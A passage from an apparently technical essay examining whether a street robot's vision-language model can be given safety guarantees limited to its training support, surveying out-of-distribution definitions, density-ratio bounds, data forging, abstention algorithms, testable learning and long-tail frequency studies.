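where each Pⱼ is a source, such as product photographs or street scenes, and αⱼ is its share. The formula has an awkward consequence even for someone who knows the mixture. Its support is the union of the supports of all the sources, and the size of a source's share makes no difference as long as it is positive. Suppose one image in a billion is random static, in which any pixel can take any value. The collection would contain about five such images, and its support would contain every image there could be.

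### A support that contains everything

Ordinary camera noise may have the same effect. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) gives every point in pixel space a positive density. Such noise makes the supports of two standard image collections coincide, although CIFAR-10 has small pictures of animals and vehicles and SVHN has house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh do not claim that real photographs have exactly this noise, and they consider it unknown, in general, whether odd inputs fall outside the support of real data.

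If noise fills the space, the mathematical support includes the person in fog, along with television static. Being in the support doesn't help the robot, because a scene can have positive probability and still be too rare to appear in the training data even once. If foggy scenes with such a device had a probability of one in 10¹⁵, the chance that five billion independent draws included one would be about five in a million.

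The model's own support is no more informative. A network that chooses between several outputs usually computes a score zᵢ for each and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

An exponential is never zero, so every output gets a positive probability unless the computer rounds a tiny number down to zero. In fog the robot's model gives "person" 0.4 per cent and "no person" 99.6 per cent, and both answers are in its support, as they are for every other image. Zhao notes that language models' token probabilities are also usually positive, although the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. For example, a sequence of fifty tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Some users have the software discard all but the most likely tokens, and then the support depends on a setting they chose.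 This kind of support is a set of outputs, so it doesn't tell the builder which images are familiar.

### The same images in other coordinates

An obvious fix is to keep only the inputs where the density is high. People usually choose the threshold λ so that the region contains a given share of the probability, say 95 per cent. Le Lan and Dinh observe that infinitely many sets contain 95 per cent of a distribution. Thresholding the density is one way to pick among them, but it can pick a different set when the same data are expressed in other coordinates.

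Suppose a function f turns each description x into a new description z = f(x) and loses no information. In one dimension the new density is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. In more than one dimension, the Jacobian determinant, which measures how f changes volume, replaces the derivative.

Suppose an engineer describes each image by its contrast c, the standard deviation of its pixels' brightness, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The density of c over the training images is 0.5 + c, so low contrast, which is typical of fog, is less common. A colleague prefers the variance, v = c², which carries the same information. The formula gives v a density of (0.5 + c) / (2c).

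| Image | Contrast | Density by contrast | Density by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in fog | 0.05 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Sharp street scene | 0.98 | 1.48 | 0.76 |

The engineer who uses contrast gets a 95 per cent region by dropping everything with a contrast below about 0.09, which excludes the person in fog. The colleague who uses variance drops everything with a contrast above about 0.97, which keeps the person in fog but excludes the sharp scene. Both know the true distribution exactly and have calculated their regions correctly.

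Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any distribution with positive density on a convex region (one without holes or dents), some continuous, reversible change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so no density threshold can separate normal inputs from odd ones. They also prove that another change can give the points almost any chosen densities while altering only one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal input and an odd one while leaving the overall distribution the same.

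Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely choose contrived coordinates, but pixel values are arbitrary coordinates too. They depend on how the manufacturer tuned the sensor and how the software processed and shrank the image, and nobody made those choices so that density would measure familiarity. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are various shades of black. The white pixels look odd to a viewer, but the blacks are spread over a thousand times the volume of the whites, so both have a density of about 0.001. A threshold can therefore flag the dark grey without flagging the white.

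Dividing p by the density of a background distribution removes the dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh find such ratios more promising, but somebody then has to guess what distribution unfamiliar inputs follow. For the robot, that means guessing at cases nobody anticipated. Another option is to divide the inputs into cells by hand and use the probability of each cell, but the result then depends on the choice of cells. Text has no continuous coordinates, but the choice of tokens causes a similar problem because it affects whether two nearly identical inputs count as one or two.

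### Closeness to the training examples

Training support can be defined as a neighbourhood of the training examples, given a choice of distance and radius. This definition assumes no underlying distribution, so it avoids the question of what distribution a web crawl samples from.

The simplest way to measure the distance between two images is to square the difference at each pixel, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose the training set includes a photograph of an empty street in fog, and the robot then sees the same street with the person in it. The person covers 2,500 of the million pixels and, because of the fog, changes each by only 10 shades. The distance is √(2,500 × 10²) = 500. If the street stays empty but better light changes every pixel by 10 shades, the distance is √(1,000,000 × 10²) = 10,000. Any radius large enough to include the brighter street also includes the image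 with the person, even if no training photograph shows anyone on such a device.

Engineers get more sensible distances from embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a network summarises its inputs. The vision-language model's own embeddings are the convenient choice, but if that model can't distinguish the low device from the fog, it will place the image close to the empty street. The image would then count as familiar because of the failure the builder wants to rule out. The builder also needs the training examples to compute any of these distances.

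### Familiar at one stage and foreign at another

Developers also train a foundation model in several stages. After pretraining, they typically tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage k its own distribution D⁽ᵏ⁾. Under its definition, an input is out of distribution for stage k if it is unlikely under D⁽ᵏ⁾ "in some specified sense", for example because its density is below a threshold τₖ or because it lies outside an estimate of that stage's support. An input is out of distribution for the foundation model if it is out of distribution for at least one stage that matters for the task.

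Their example is a coding request in an unusual format. Similar code may have been common in the pretraining data, while the format never appeared in the training instructions. In that case, the model has learned enough to answer but still fails to follow the request.

The robot's model could fail in this way too. Its pretraining may have included many hand-cranked devices, while every later example with a question about a person's distance showed someone on foot. The model might then name the device correctly but still output a probability of 0.4 per cent when the robot asks whether a person is within five metres. Training on a few hundred photographs of the device paired with the robot's own question might help where more photographs with ordinary captions might not.

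The definition is useful for diagnosing failures, but it doesn't fix a boundary between inputs that are in distribution and those that are out of it. Wang and colleagues let the user decide what "unlikely" means, where to put each threshold, how to estimate a support, and which stages matter. The choice of stages can determine the result, because an input counts as in distribution only if it is in distribution for every relevant stage. A developer may run one of the tuning stages on text alone, and if the user counts that stage as relevant, every camera image is out of distribution.

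Wang and colleagues also grade how much an outsider can see of each stage:

| Grade | What is available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observable | A representative sample | Tuning that the builder does itself, on its own photographs |
| Partially observable | Summary statistics, or a sample that is not representative | Pretraining that the developer describes only in an EU summary |
| Unobservable | No sample | Pretraining that the developer keeps secret |

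The examples are not theirs. The grades are clear enough for most purposes, but "representative" still has the old problem. A sample can only be representative of a particular distribution, and for a web crawl it is unclear which one.

Wang and colleagues argue that when nobody can list the possible changes in advance, no set fixed at design time, including the support of a training distribution, can cover everything that will happen. They therefore do not expect better definitions to solve the problem, and would rather have systems that look for signs of trouble and then consult tools, documents or people. This is persuasive for a chatbot, but less so for a robot that travels at walking pace, since its builder can decide where and when it runs.

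### How researchers proceed without a definition

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, call it "very difficult, if not impossible" to define out-of-distribution inputs for a language model in general, partly because the training collections are so large. They think a definition is more feasible for a specific application, where an input is out of distribution if it is unrelated to the task or differs greatly from the task's normal data.

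This replaces the training distribution with another one, as researchers who work on image classifiers do openly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark, defines out-of-distribution data as data with arbitrarily small density under a reference distribution. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the meaning of "distribution" depends on the application, and for most tasks it should be the distribution of labels. By that rule the person in fog is in distribution, because "person" is one of the two answers the robot's model can give. *Epistemic Deep Learning* notes that other researchers also count changes of style or context. They would consider the same image out of distribution.

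Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask how to define a shift between training and test data when a model may have seen the test data in pretraining. They consider how to design a fair evaluation an open problem and describe two ways around it. One is to discard the pretrained weights and train every model from scratch, which is expensive and doesn't help a builder who wants to know about the pretrained model.

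Researchers can instead take new photographs. The ObjectNet collection consists of such photographs, with objects turned at odd angles, unusual viewpoints and varied backgrounds. Models trained on ImageNet, an older standard collection, did far worse on these pictures. But Yu and colleagues warn that later crawls may pick up ObjectNet or images like it. Also, although new photographs are certainly not in the training set, they may still lie in a high-density region or close to a training example.

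*Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) compares two parts of a tweet collection without using the pretraining data. Software had inferred the writer's mood from emoticons for the 1.6 million tweets in one part, and people had judged it for the 359 tweets in the other. Vargas and colleagues passed both parts through six pretrained language models and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The two parts visibly separated with five of the six models.

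If the embeddings of two samples follow different distributions, then so do the samples. The converse is not always true, because a network can give different inputs the same embedding. Vargas and colleagues describe their method as ad hoc and qualitative. A robot builder could use it to check whether this winter's camera images differ from last summer's, but not to find out which set the pretraining data resembled.

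### Clear cases

The notion can still be useful without a sharp boundary, just as a man of two metres is tall even though "tall" has no exact cutoff. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) criticises the notion as ambiguous but accepts that a picture of a dinosaur is clearly out of distribution for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes do not include dinosaurs. It also describes an attempt to make a less ambiguous test collection for ImageNet, in which two people judged each image independently and an image was included only if both called it out of distribution. Similarly, a pedestrian in daylight is surely familiar to the robot's model under any definition.

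Clear cases are enough for many purposes, such as choosing test images, but a proof covers every input in some set D, and the verifier cannot use it unless D is precisely defined. The support would not need a precise definition if the builder could prove a worst-case bound for the largest set that anybody might reasonably call the support, because the bound would also hold for every subset. But nobody has such a bound for a vision-language model, and an average error rate does not carry over to subsets, as the robot's rare runs in fog showed.

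The builder could instead let D contain only the clear cases. The robot would then have to recognise from the image alone, twice a second, whether it was looking at one. Two people agreeing about some photographs doesn't give the robot a rule for this, and a second network that imitated their judgement would need its own guarantee. Pretraining also makes clear cases rarer, at least for images outside the training data. The dinosaur is clearly outside because everybody knows the ten classes, but hardly any kind of picture is clearly missing from five billion photographs. X-rays, infrared images and paintings of dinosaurs are all on the web.

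A more practical option is to define D by conditions that instruments can measure, such as daylight, dry ground and at least 200 metres of visibility. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes this approach, making safety claims conditional on a declared operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system may run, and using its bounds to decide what counts as outside. The verifier can work with such a set, and the robot would stay at the depot in fog. But the set doesn't depend on the training data. On a clear day, a person on a hand-cranked device is inside it whether or not the model trained on a picture of one, so the builder still has to find the model's error rate there by some other means.

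## Whether a guarantee limited to the training support is well defined

Suppose the robot's builder settles on one of these sets, for want of a better one, and calls it S. A support-restricted guarantee is then a short argument:

1. The component's error is small on S.
2. In deployment, inputs rarely fall outside S.
3. Therefore the component's error in deployment is small.

An argument like this can be useless because its terms have no definite meaning, because nobody can check its premises, or because its conclusion is too weak to help. Each of these faults can occur without the others. For example, the number of people who crossed a given street in 1950 is definite, but nobody can check it now.

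The conclusion would follow if the error were small for every input in S, but learning theory normally guarantees only a small average error over the training distribution. A robot in a foggy town meets some rare inputs far more often than they appear on the web, so the argument also needs a premise that limits how much more often.

### Closing the gap

P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution of inputs in deployment, with densities p and q. The loss ℓ(x) measures how bad the component's answer to x is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the robot it is 1 if a person is within five metres and the robot does not brake, and 0 otherwise. L_P and L_Q are the average losses under P and Q.

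The derivation assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes between training and deployment but the correct answer to any given input does not. It also assumes a number W such that q(x) ≤ W · p(x) for every x in S. In other words, no input in S is more than W times as common in deployment as in training. Now split the deployment loss into two parts:

L_Q = ∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx over S + ∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx outside S.

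Inside S, replacing q by W · p can only increase the integral, so that part is at most W · L_P. Outside S the loss is at most 1, so that part is at most the probability of leaving S. Hence

L_Q ≤ W · L_P + Q(x outside S).

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use the same step to limit how often a cautious classifier declines to answer.

Suppose the average training loss is 0.001, W is 50, and the robot leaves S in 1 per cent of its decisions. The bound on the average deployment loss is then 50 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.06, which is sixty times the training loss. A network can reach this bound. Suppose fog appears in 0.1 per cent of training images and 5 per cent of deployment images, and the network errs on every foggy image and on no other image in S. Its average loss in training is 0.001, but fog alone contributes 0.05 in deployment. If the network also errs on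 everything outside S, that adds the remaining 0.01.

An error rate of 0.06 is far too high for the robot. It is an average for each decision taken on its own, so it guarantees only that the chance of making n decisions without error is at least 1 − 0.06n. This bound falls below zero at the seventeenth decision, after eight and a half seconds of driving. A 99 per cent guarantee for an eight-hour shift needs an error rate of about 0.00000017. Even if the robot never left S, a W of 50 would then require an average training loss of about 3.5 in a billion, or about seventeen mistakes in the five billion photographs.

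### What the bound leaves undefined

The bound removes one difficulty with the word "support". The builder can choose any W and let S be the set of inputs for which q(x) ≤ W · p(x). The ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, so the engineer who measures contrast and the colleague who measures variance get the same S. An input that can occur in deployment but has a training density of zero falls outside S. Every term has a definite meaning once somebody has fixed P, Q and W.

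But the photographs don't determine P, so somebody still has to choose it. If P describes only a second crawl on the same day, foggy scenes with hand-cranked devices may have a density of zero, in which case no finite W brings them into S. If P describes every photograph that people might have posted, some finite W includes them. The bound therefore depends on the choice of P, even though the network and the street stay the same.

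A broader definition of the support reduces one term of the bound but increases the other. For example, a little random static in the collection puts every possible image inside the support. The builder could then let S contain everything, and the robot would never leave it, but W could have hundreds of thousands of digits.

So the guarantee is well defined relative to a chosen P. That would satisfy a mathematician, but the verifier needs numbers.

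### Three numbers that nobody has

Nobody has measured L_P for the robot's task. The developer has a pretraining loss, but it measures how well the model predicts captions and other text. A photograph captioned "my uncle at the market" comes with no record of whether the uncle was within five metres of the camera. No general formula converts a loss on captions into a rate of failures to brake, so L_P would remain unknown even if the developer published every training statistic.

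With access to the collection, the builder could label a random sample by hand. If the network made no errors on 10,000 photographs, L_P would be below 0.0003 with 95 per cent confidence, and a W of 50 would then give a bound of 0.015 on L_Q. However, if the builder instead labelled 10,000 independent images from the robot's own streets and the network again made no errors, the builder could conclude with the same confidence that L_Q was below 0.0003 at the time, without needing W.

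To find W, the builder needs to compare densities in training and deployment. The robot's camera provides samples from Q. If the builder also had samples from P, it could train a classifier on equal numbers of each. The density ratio at an image is c / (1 − c), where c is the ideal classifier's probability that the image came from deployment. But W is the maximum ratio, and samples give little information about the rarest inputs. Suppose one kind of scene makes up 0.1 per cent of deployment images and does not appear among 10,000 training images. Its share of the training distribution could be anything from zero to 0.03 per cent, so its ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to infinity.

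The probability of leaving S is no easier to find. The builder can record thousands of journeys but, without knowing p, can't tell which of the recorded images are inside S. Membership inference doesn't help, because it only tests whether a particular example was in the training data, and it does even that poorly.

Even without measuring any of this, one can estimate how small the bound could be. Suppose only one photograph in a million on the web shows pavement from a height of 60 centimetres, as the robot's camera does. With a W of 50, the inputs in S can then account for at most 50 millionths of what the robot sees. Its inputs would be outside S almost all the time, and the second term of the bound would be close to 1. To bring everything the robot sees into S, W has to be at least a million, and with an L_P of 0.001 the first term is then at least 1,000. Whatever W the builder chooses,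 the bound is at least the smaller of 1 and L_P divided by the share of training data that resembles deployment. A bound of 1 is useless because the loss can never exceed 1, so in this example the bound is informative only when L_P is below one in a million. Web-scale training makes this worse, because any particular robot's surroundings make up a smaller share of a broader collection.

The assumption of covariate shift is also doubtful. A figure 200 pixels tall may be four metres from one camera and eight metres from a camera with a longer lens. Two identical images can therefore have different correct answers, and a model trained on photographs taken with many different lenses can be accurate on web images but wrong on images taken on the pavement. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same assumption and note that it fails in some applications. In their example of detecting illegal images,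 the correct answer changes if the law changes.

### The same model from different data

An outsider might hope to recover the support from the model itself, but a very simple model shows that this is impossible in general. Fit a line through the origin, y = ax, to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2). The method of least squares sets the slope to

a = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 1.

If we add the point (100, 100), the slope becomes (1 + 4 + 10,000) / (1 + 4 + 10,000), which is still 1. The training set that ends at 2 and the one that extends to 100 therefore produce the same line. Someone who receives only the line cannot tell from its single parameter whether 100 was in the data.

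Neural networks have a similar property. Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the loss, and for the usual losses this gradient is zero on any example whose label equals the network's output. Adding any image to the training data, labelled with the finished network's own output, would therefore contribute nothing to the gradient at the final weights. So the robot's weights are compatible with a training set that included the image of the person in fog, labelled 0.4 per cent. Such labels are realistic, because a distilled model learns from its teacher's probabilities. However, the argument is weaker than it was for the line, because training from scratch with the extra image might have ended at different weights.

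In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) address that weakness by following the whole course of training. They study unlearning, which means removing a training example's influence on a model, for instance after a user withdraws permission. Some researchers had considered an example unlearned if the model's weights were close to those that training without the example would have produced. Thudi and colleagues object that training with the example and training without it can produce the same weights.

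The method, called forging, relies on how developers train networks. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and moves the weights by the average of their gradients. A different batch with nearly the same average moves the weights to nearly the same place. Someone who holds the full training record can therefore replace every batch that contains an unwanted example with a batch that doesn't but has nearly the same average gradient, and leave the recorded weights unchanged.

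They tried this on LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To replace a batch of 1,000 examples, they drew many random batches without the unwanted digit and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. The distance between the new weights and the recorded ones was about one part in a million. When they drew from only 1,000 digits, a sixtieth of the data, the distance was still below 0.0001. They also proved that, for any tolerance, almost every data set is part of a larger one that a completely different data set can imitate, provided the forger can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples.

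*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) qualifies these results. Existing forgeries do not match the original gradients closely enough, so a verifier who repeats the training steps can detect them. Infinitely many batches may have exactly the right gradient, but finding one made up of admissible data is hard. This helps an auditor with access to the developer's checkpoints, but not the robot's builder, who has the final weights at best.

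Thudi and colleagues establish that a model doesn't determine its training set. They don't establish that it could have come from data with a very different support, because their forged batches contained digits from the same collection and in their proofs both data sets come from one distribution. That further claim depends on the line and on the argument from zero gradients.

Neither argument rules out evidence that a particular text was in the training data. For example, if a model completes a long and unusual passage word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. But a proof that quantifies over S needs S to be definite, and the weights alone do not determine S.

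### If only the function matters

One might reply that safety does not depend on how the network's weights were produced. Whether the robot brakes depends on what its network computes, and the two fits of the line make the same prediction at 100, so if one is correct there, the other is too. On this view, the training support is only evidence about the network, and anyone with better evidence can ignore it.

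This is largely right, but an error is a mismatch between the network's output and the world, so the function alone does not determine whether there is one. If somebody measured the true value at an input of 100 and got 100, the line is correct at that point. Without that measurement, the true curve might level off at 10, which would make the line wrong by 90 there. Someone with all three points and someone with only two would use the same line, but only the first has a reason to trust it at 100.

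If the support matters only as evidence, someone must have that evidence. Two identical brake pads are equally strong even if the test certificate for one has been lost, but an inspector should approve only the pad with a certificate. Similarly, the robot's network may have learned from thousands of hand-cranked devices and may be excellent at detecting them. If so, the robot is safer than its builder can justify claiming. A guarantee "for inputs in the support" is useless to the verifier if nobody can say which inputs those are.

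On this reply, the builder can instead look for any evidence that relates the network's outputs to correct answers, whatever its source. Photographs without the right labels are not very good evidence of this kind.

### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

The builder might not need a formula for S if a program could learn from examples which inputs lie outside it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution. It is then tested on a mixture of inputs from that distribution and from one it has never seen, and has to classify the former and flag the latter. The paper calls the task learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable result as the number of examples grows, for every pair of distributions in a given family.

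If the family includes all pairs of distributions over familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the task is not learnable with any class of detectors that can both flag and accept inputs, because the two distributions can overlap. For example, both may contain foggy streets, and whether it is better to flag such a street depends on how common it is among unfamiliar inputs, which the learner has no information about.

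Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, out-of-distribution detection is not learnable with a class of detectors of finite VC dimension, even if the supports of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap. The VC dimension, a measure of a class's flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A finite value normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning works. With fully connected networks and separate supports, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

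Digital images satisfy that condition, but this helps little. The number of possible images is finite but astronomically large, and without further assumptions, any image the learner has not seen could lie outside the training support. The only safe detector would therefore accept nothing but exact copies of its training examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which assumptions would be enough to make OOD detection learnable. They distinguish two standards. In uniform learning, one can state in advance how many examples the learner needs for a given accuracy. In non-uniform learning, the learner eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution.

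| Assumption | Uniform learning | Non-uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known size separates the supports | Possible if the training support has a known maximum width | Possible |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes only gradually, at a known maximum rate | Possible if the training support has a known maximum width | Possible |
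| No overlap, and the training support is convex, in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| The same, and the training distribution has a density | Impossible | Possible |

The result in the top row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues and gives a lower bound on the error rate. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) for all separate supports. When α is 1 per cent, this bound is 0.99 per cent. A detector that never flags anything is wrong 1 per cent of the time, so the best possible guarantee improves on it by only 0.01 percentage points.

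When the support has a known gap τ, the detector can accept every input within a distance τ of some training example. No unfamiliar input is that close, so the detector never accepts one. This justifies the neighbourhood definition of the support, but only for someone who knows the gap. In the earlier example, the image of the person in fog was at a pixel distance of 500 from a photograph of the empty street, while a change of light moved the image of the same street by 10,000. For the person to count as unfamiliar, τ has to be below 500, and the detector would then also reject the street in better light.

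Garov and Chaudhuri think that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this sort. That is plausible when people can examine the data, but if the pretraining data is hidden, nobody can check it for a gap or measure distances from its examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors which require training samples "lose their footing" with proprietary models.

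### Learning when to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues set a more modest goal. Their learner may refuse to answer, and it only has to avoid wrong answers, not identify every unfamiliar input. For the robot, refusing means braking. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, and it outputs a classifier h and a set of inputs on which to use it. It succeeds if errors on Q and refusals on P are both rare, whatever Q is.

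Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same class of classifiers for one that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled ones.
3. Refuse to answer wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until there is no such classifier left.

The proof assumes that the class contains the correct classifier, which agrees with h on the training examples because h fits them perfectly. If h were wrong about many of the remaining unlabelled inputs, the correct classifier would disagree with h on those inputs, so the search would have found a candidate and could not have stopped.

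The unlabelled examples are necessary, as *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) also notes. An adversary who finds a single input that h gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. Each copy looks normal by itself, so the repetition is suspicious only when the batch is examined as a whole. This can happen to the robot without an adversary, since someone who stays in front of the camera for ten seconds produces twenty nearly identical images.

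For n labelled and n unlabelled examples and a class of VC dimension d, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ and has the form

errors on Q ≤ 2ε and refusals on P ≤ ε, where ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With a million examples of each kind, δ = 0.05 and a VC dimension of only 10, ε is about 0.034, so the bound on errors is nearly 7 per cent. A network with billions of parameters has a far larger VC dimension, which makes the bound meaningless. Better mathematics could improve the constants but not remove the problem, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better than a multiple of √(d/n).

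The guarantee limits the refusal rate on P, but the robot will operate on Q. The refusal rate on Q can be higher by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no inputs in common. A classifier could separate web photographs from the robot's camera images almost perfectly, so this distance is close to 1 and the robot might brake constantly, which would be safe but useless.

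A variant called URejectron decides which inputs to reject without using labels. It searches for two classifiers that agree with each other on the training inputs but disagree on many deployment inputs. In an experiment with handwritten letters, the training data were lower-case and the test data included capitals. The algorithm rejected mostly capitals and stayed accurate on the rest. URejectron can be combined with a classifier from elsewhere, so it looks well suited to a pretrained model that was not trained on the robot's task. But it needs a sample of the inputs that the model was trained on.

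### Testing a deployment before accepting it

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject a whole deployment instead of single inputs. It again receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment examples. It then either rejects or returns a classifier, subject to two conditions, each with high probability:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier's error in deployment is at most ε, whatever the deployment distribution is.
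- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs follow the training distribution, the learner accepts.

This is almost exactly what the robot's builder wants before sending the robot to a new town. Klivans and colleagues test only the properties of the two distributions that affect the classifier, because testing whether the distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. If all moments up to some degree match, any polynomial of half that degree that fits well in training also fits well in deployment. The method works for classes of classifiers that such polynomials can approximate closely enough from above and below.

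These are simple classes, such as halfspaces (classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary) and decision trees, and the training inputs must follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. For some other classes, every valid learner needs exponential time. Error is also unavoidable when no single classifier in the class is accurate in both training and deployment. If λ is the smallest sum of training and deployment error that a classifier in the class can achieve, no learner can guarantee an error below λ by more than a constant factor. The two cameras with different lenses could make λ large.

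*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks. It still requires labelled training examples and a training distribution in which extreme values are very rare. Its fastest algorithm applies to networks with one hidden layer.

None of these methods certifies a model that somebody else has already trained, because the learner returns its own classifier. The builder could get around this by leaving the vision-language model unchanged and training only a small classifier on its embeddings, using the company's own labelled photographs. P would then be the distribution of those photographs, and the builder could sample from it at will. If the small classifier is linear, it is also a halfspace, the class that Klivans and colleagues handle best.

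The required sample sizes are still impractically large. Their theorem requires at least d⁴ / (ε²δ) unlabelled deployment examples for halfspaces through the origin and training inputs from a family of bell-like distributions. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 2 × 10¹⁷ images, or three billion years of driving at two images per second. A much smaller sample would probably be enough in practice, but this theorem would not cover it.

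In such a scheme the pretraining data no longer appear in the premises, because the pretrained network is a fixed function that turns images into lists of numbers. But S shrinks from whatever the web contained to the kinds of street the company has photographed. If none of its photographs shows a hand-cranked device in fog, the guarantee doesn't cover one.

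## Whether coverage by the training data makes a component reliable

So far, the robot's builder has lacked a complete list of the training photographs, proof that the developer used nothing else, and a measure of which photographs are relevant to a given camera image. With all three, the builder could count an input as covered if the training set contains relevant examples under that measure. A support-restricted guarantee would then be definite, but it would still depend on the network answering covered inputs correctly, which is an assumption. A builder who stops the robot at every uncovered input also assumes the converse, that the network can't be trusted there.

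### Counting examples

The best evidence for both assumptions comes from studies that count training examples. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, their software counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those with 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, reaching 85 per cent would take ten million documents per question.

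People who could read the background text did best on questions about the rarest things, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Both versions did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many, so the documents were at least part of the reason the first version did better on them.

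Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied models that relate images to text, which are closer to the robot's. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests. For each concept they counted the training pictures in which both the caption and an image-tagging network indicated it. Across 34 models, the relationship was approximately

performance = a + b · log(number of examples),

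so each equal step in performance required multiplying the examples. Common concepts might also have more training pictures that nearly duplicate the test pictures. To rule this out, Udandarao and colleagues deleted the 50 million most similar pictures from a collection of 200 million and repeated the analysis. Performance changed a great deal, but the trend remained.

Models with fully public training data allow more exact counts. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, searched the training text of OLMo 2 for the names of people, places and other entities, then asked the model four-option multiple-choice questions. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 87 per cent of questions correctly for the most frequent entities and 54 per cent for entities that occur exactly once. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 92 and 68 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so even a single mention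 helps a good deal.

These are averages, and a count doesn't reliably predict whether a model will answer any single question correctly. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same thing. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but it called Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, an actor. In a preliminary test, changing the name affected whether Pythia-12B was right in 23.7 per cent of pairs. Aliases and abbreviations mattered more than differences in spelling, which had little effect. The robot's camera may cause the same problem, since a device that is common in web photographs taken at eye level could be hard to recognise from 60 centimetres above the pavement.

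The counts also depend on how each study defines relevance. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, only 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts single sentences that mention both entities, and a search for exact names, like the one by Ye and colleagues, can miss paraphrases. The robot's builder would have to decide whether a picture of a hand-cranked device in sunshine counts as coverage of one in fog.

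### How much the data leave out

A full list of examples also makes it possible to estimate how much is missing from it. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, approximates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the share of observations that are the only one of their kind, called singletons.

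Say the builder records 10,000 encounters on the pavement and sorts them into kinds by device, posture and weather. If 2,000 of the encounters are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is

2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2,

so about one new encounter in five will be of a new kind. To see why, remove one encounter at random and check whether the other 9,999 include its kind. The chance that they don't is exactly 2,000 in 10,000. If the encounters are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the next one is in the same position as the one removed.

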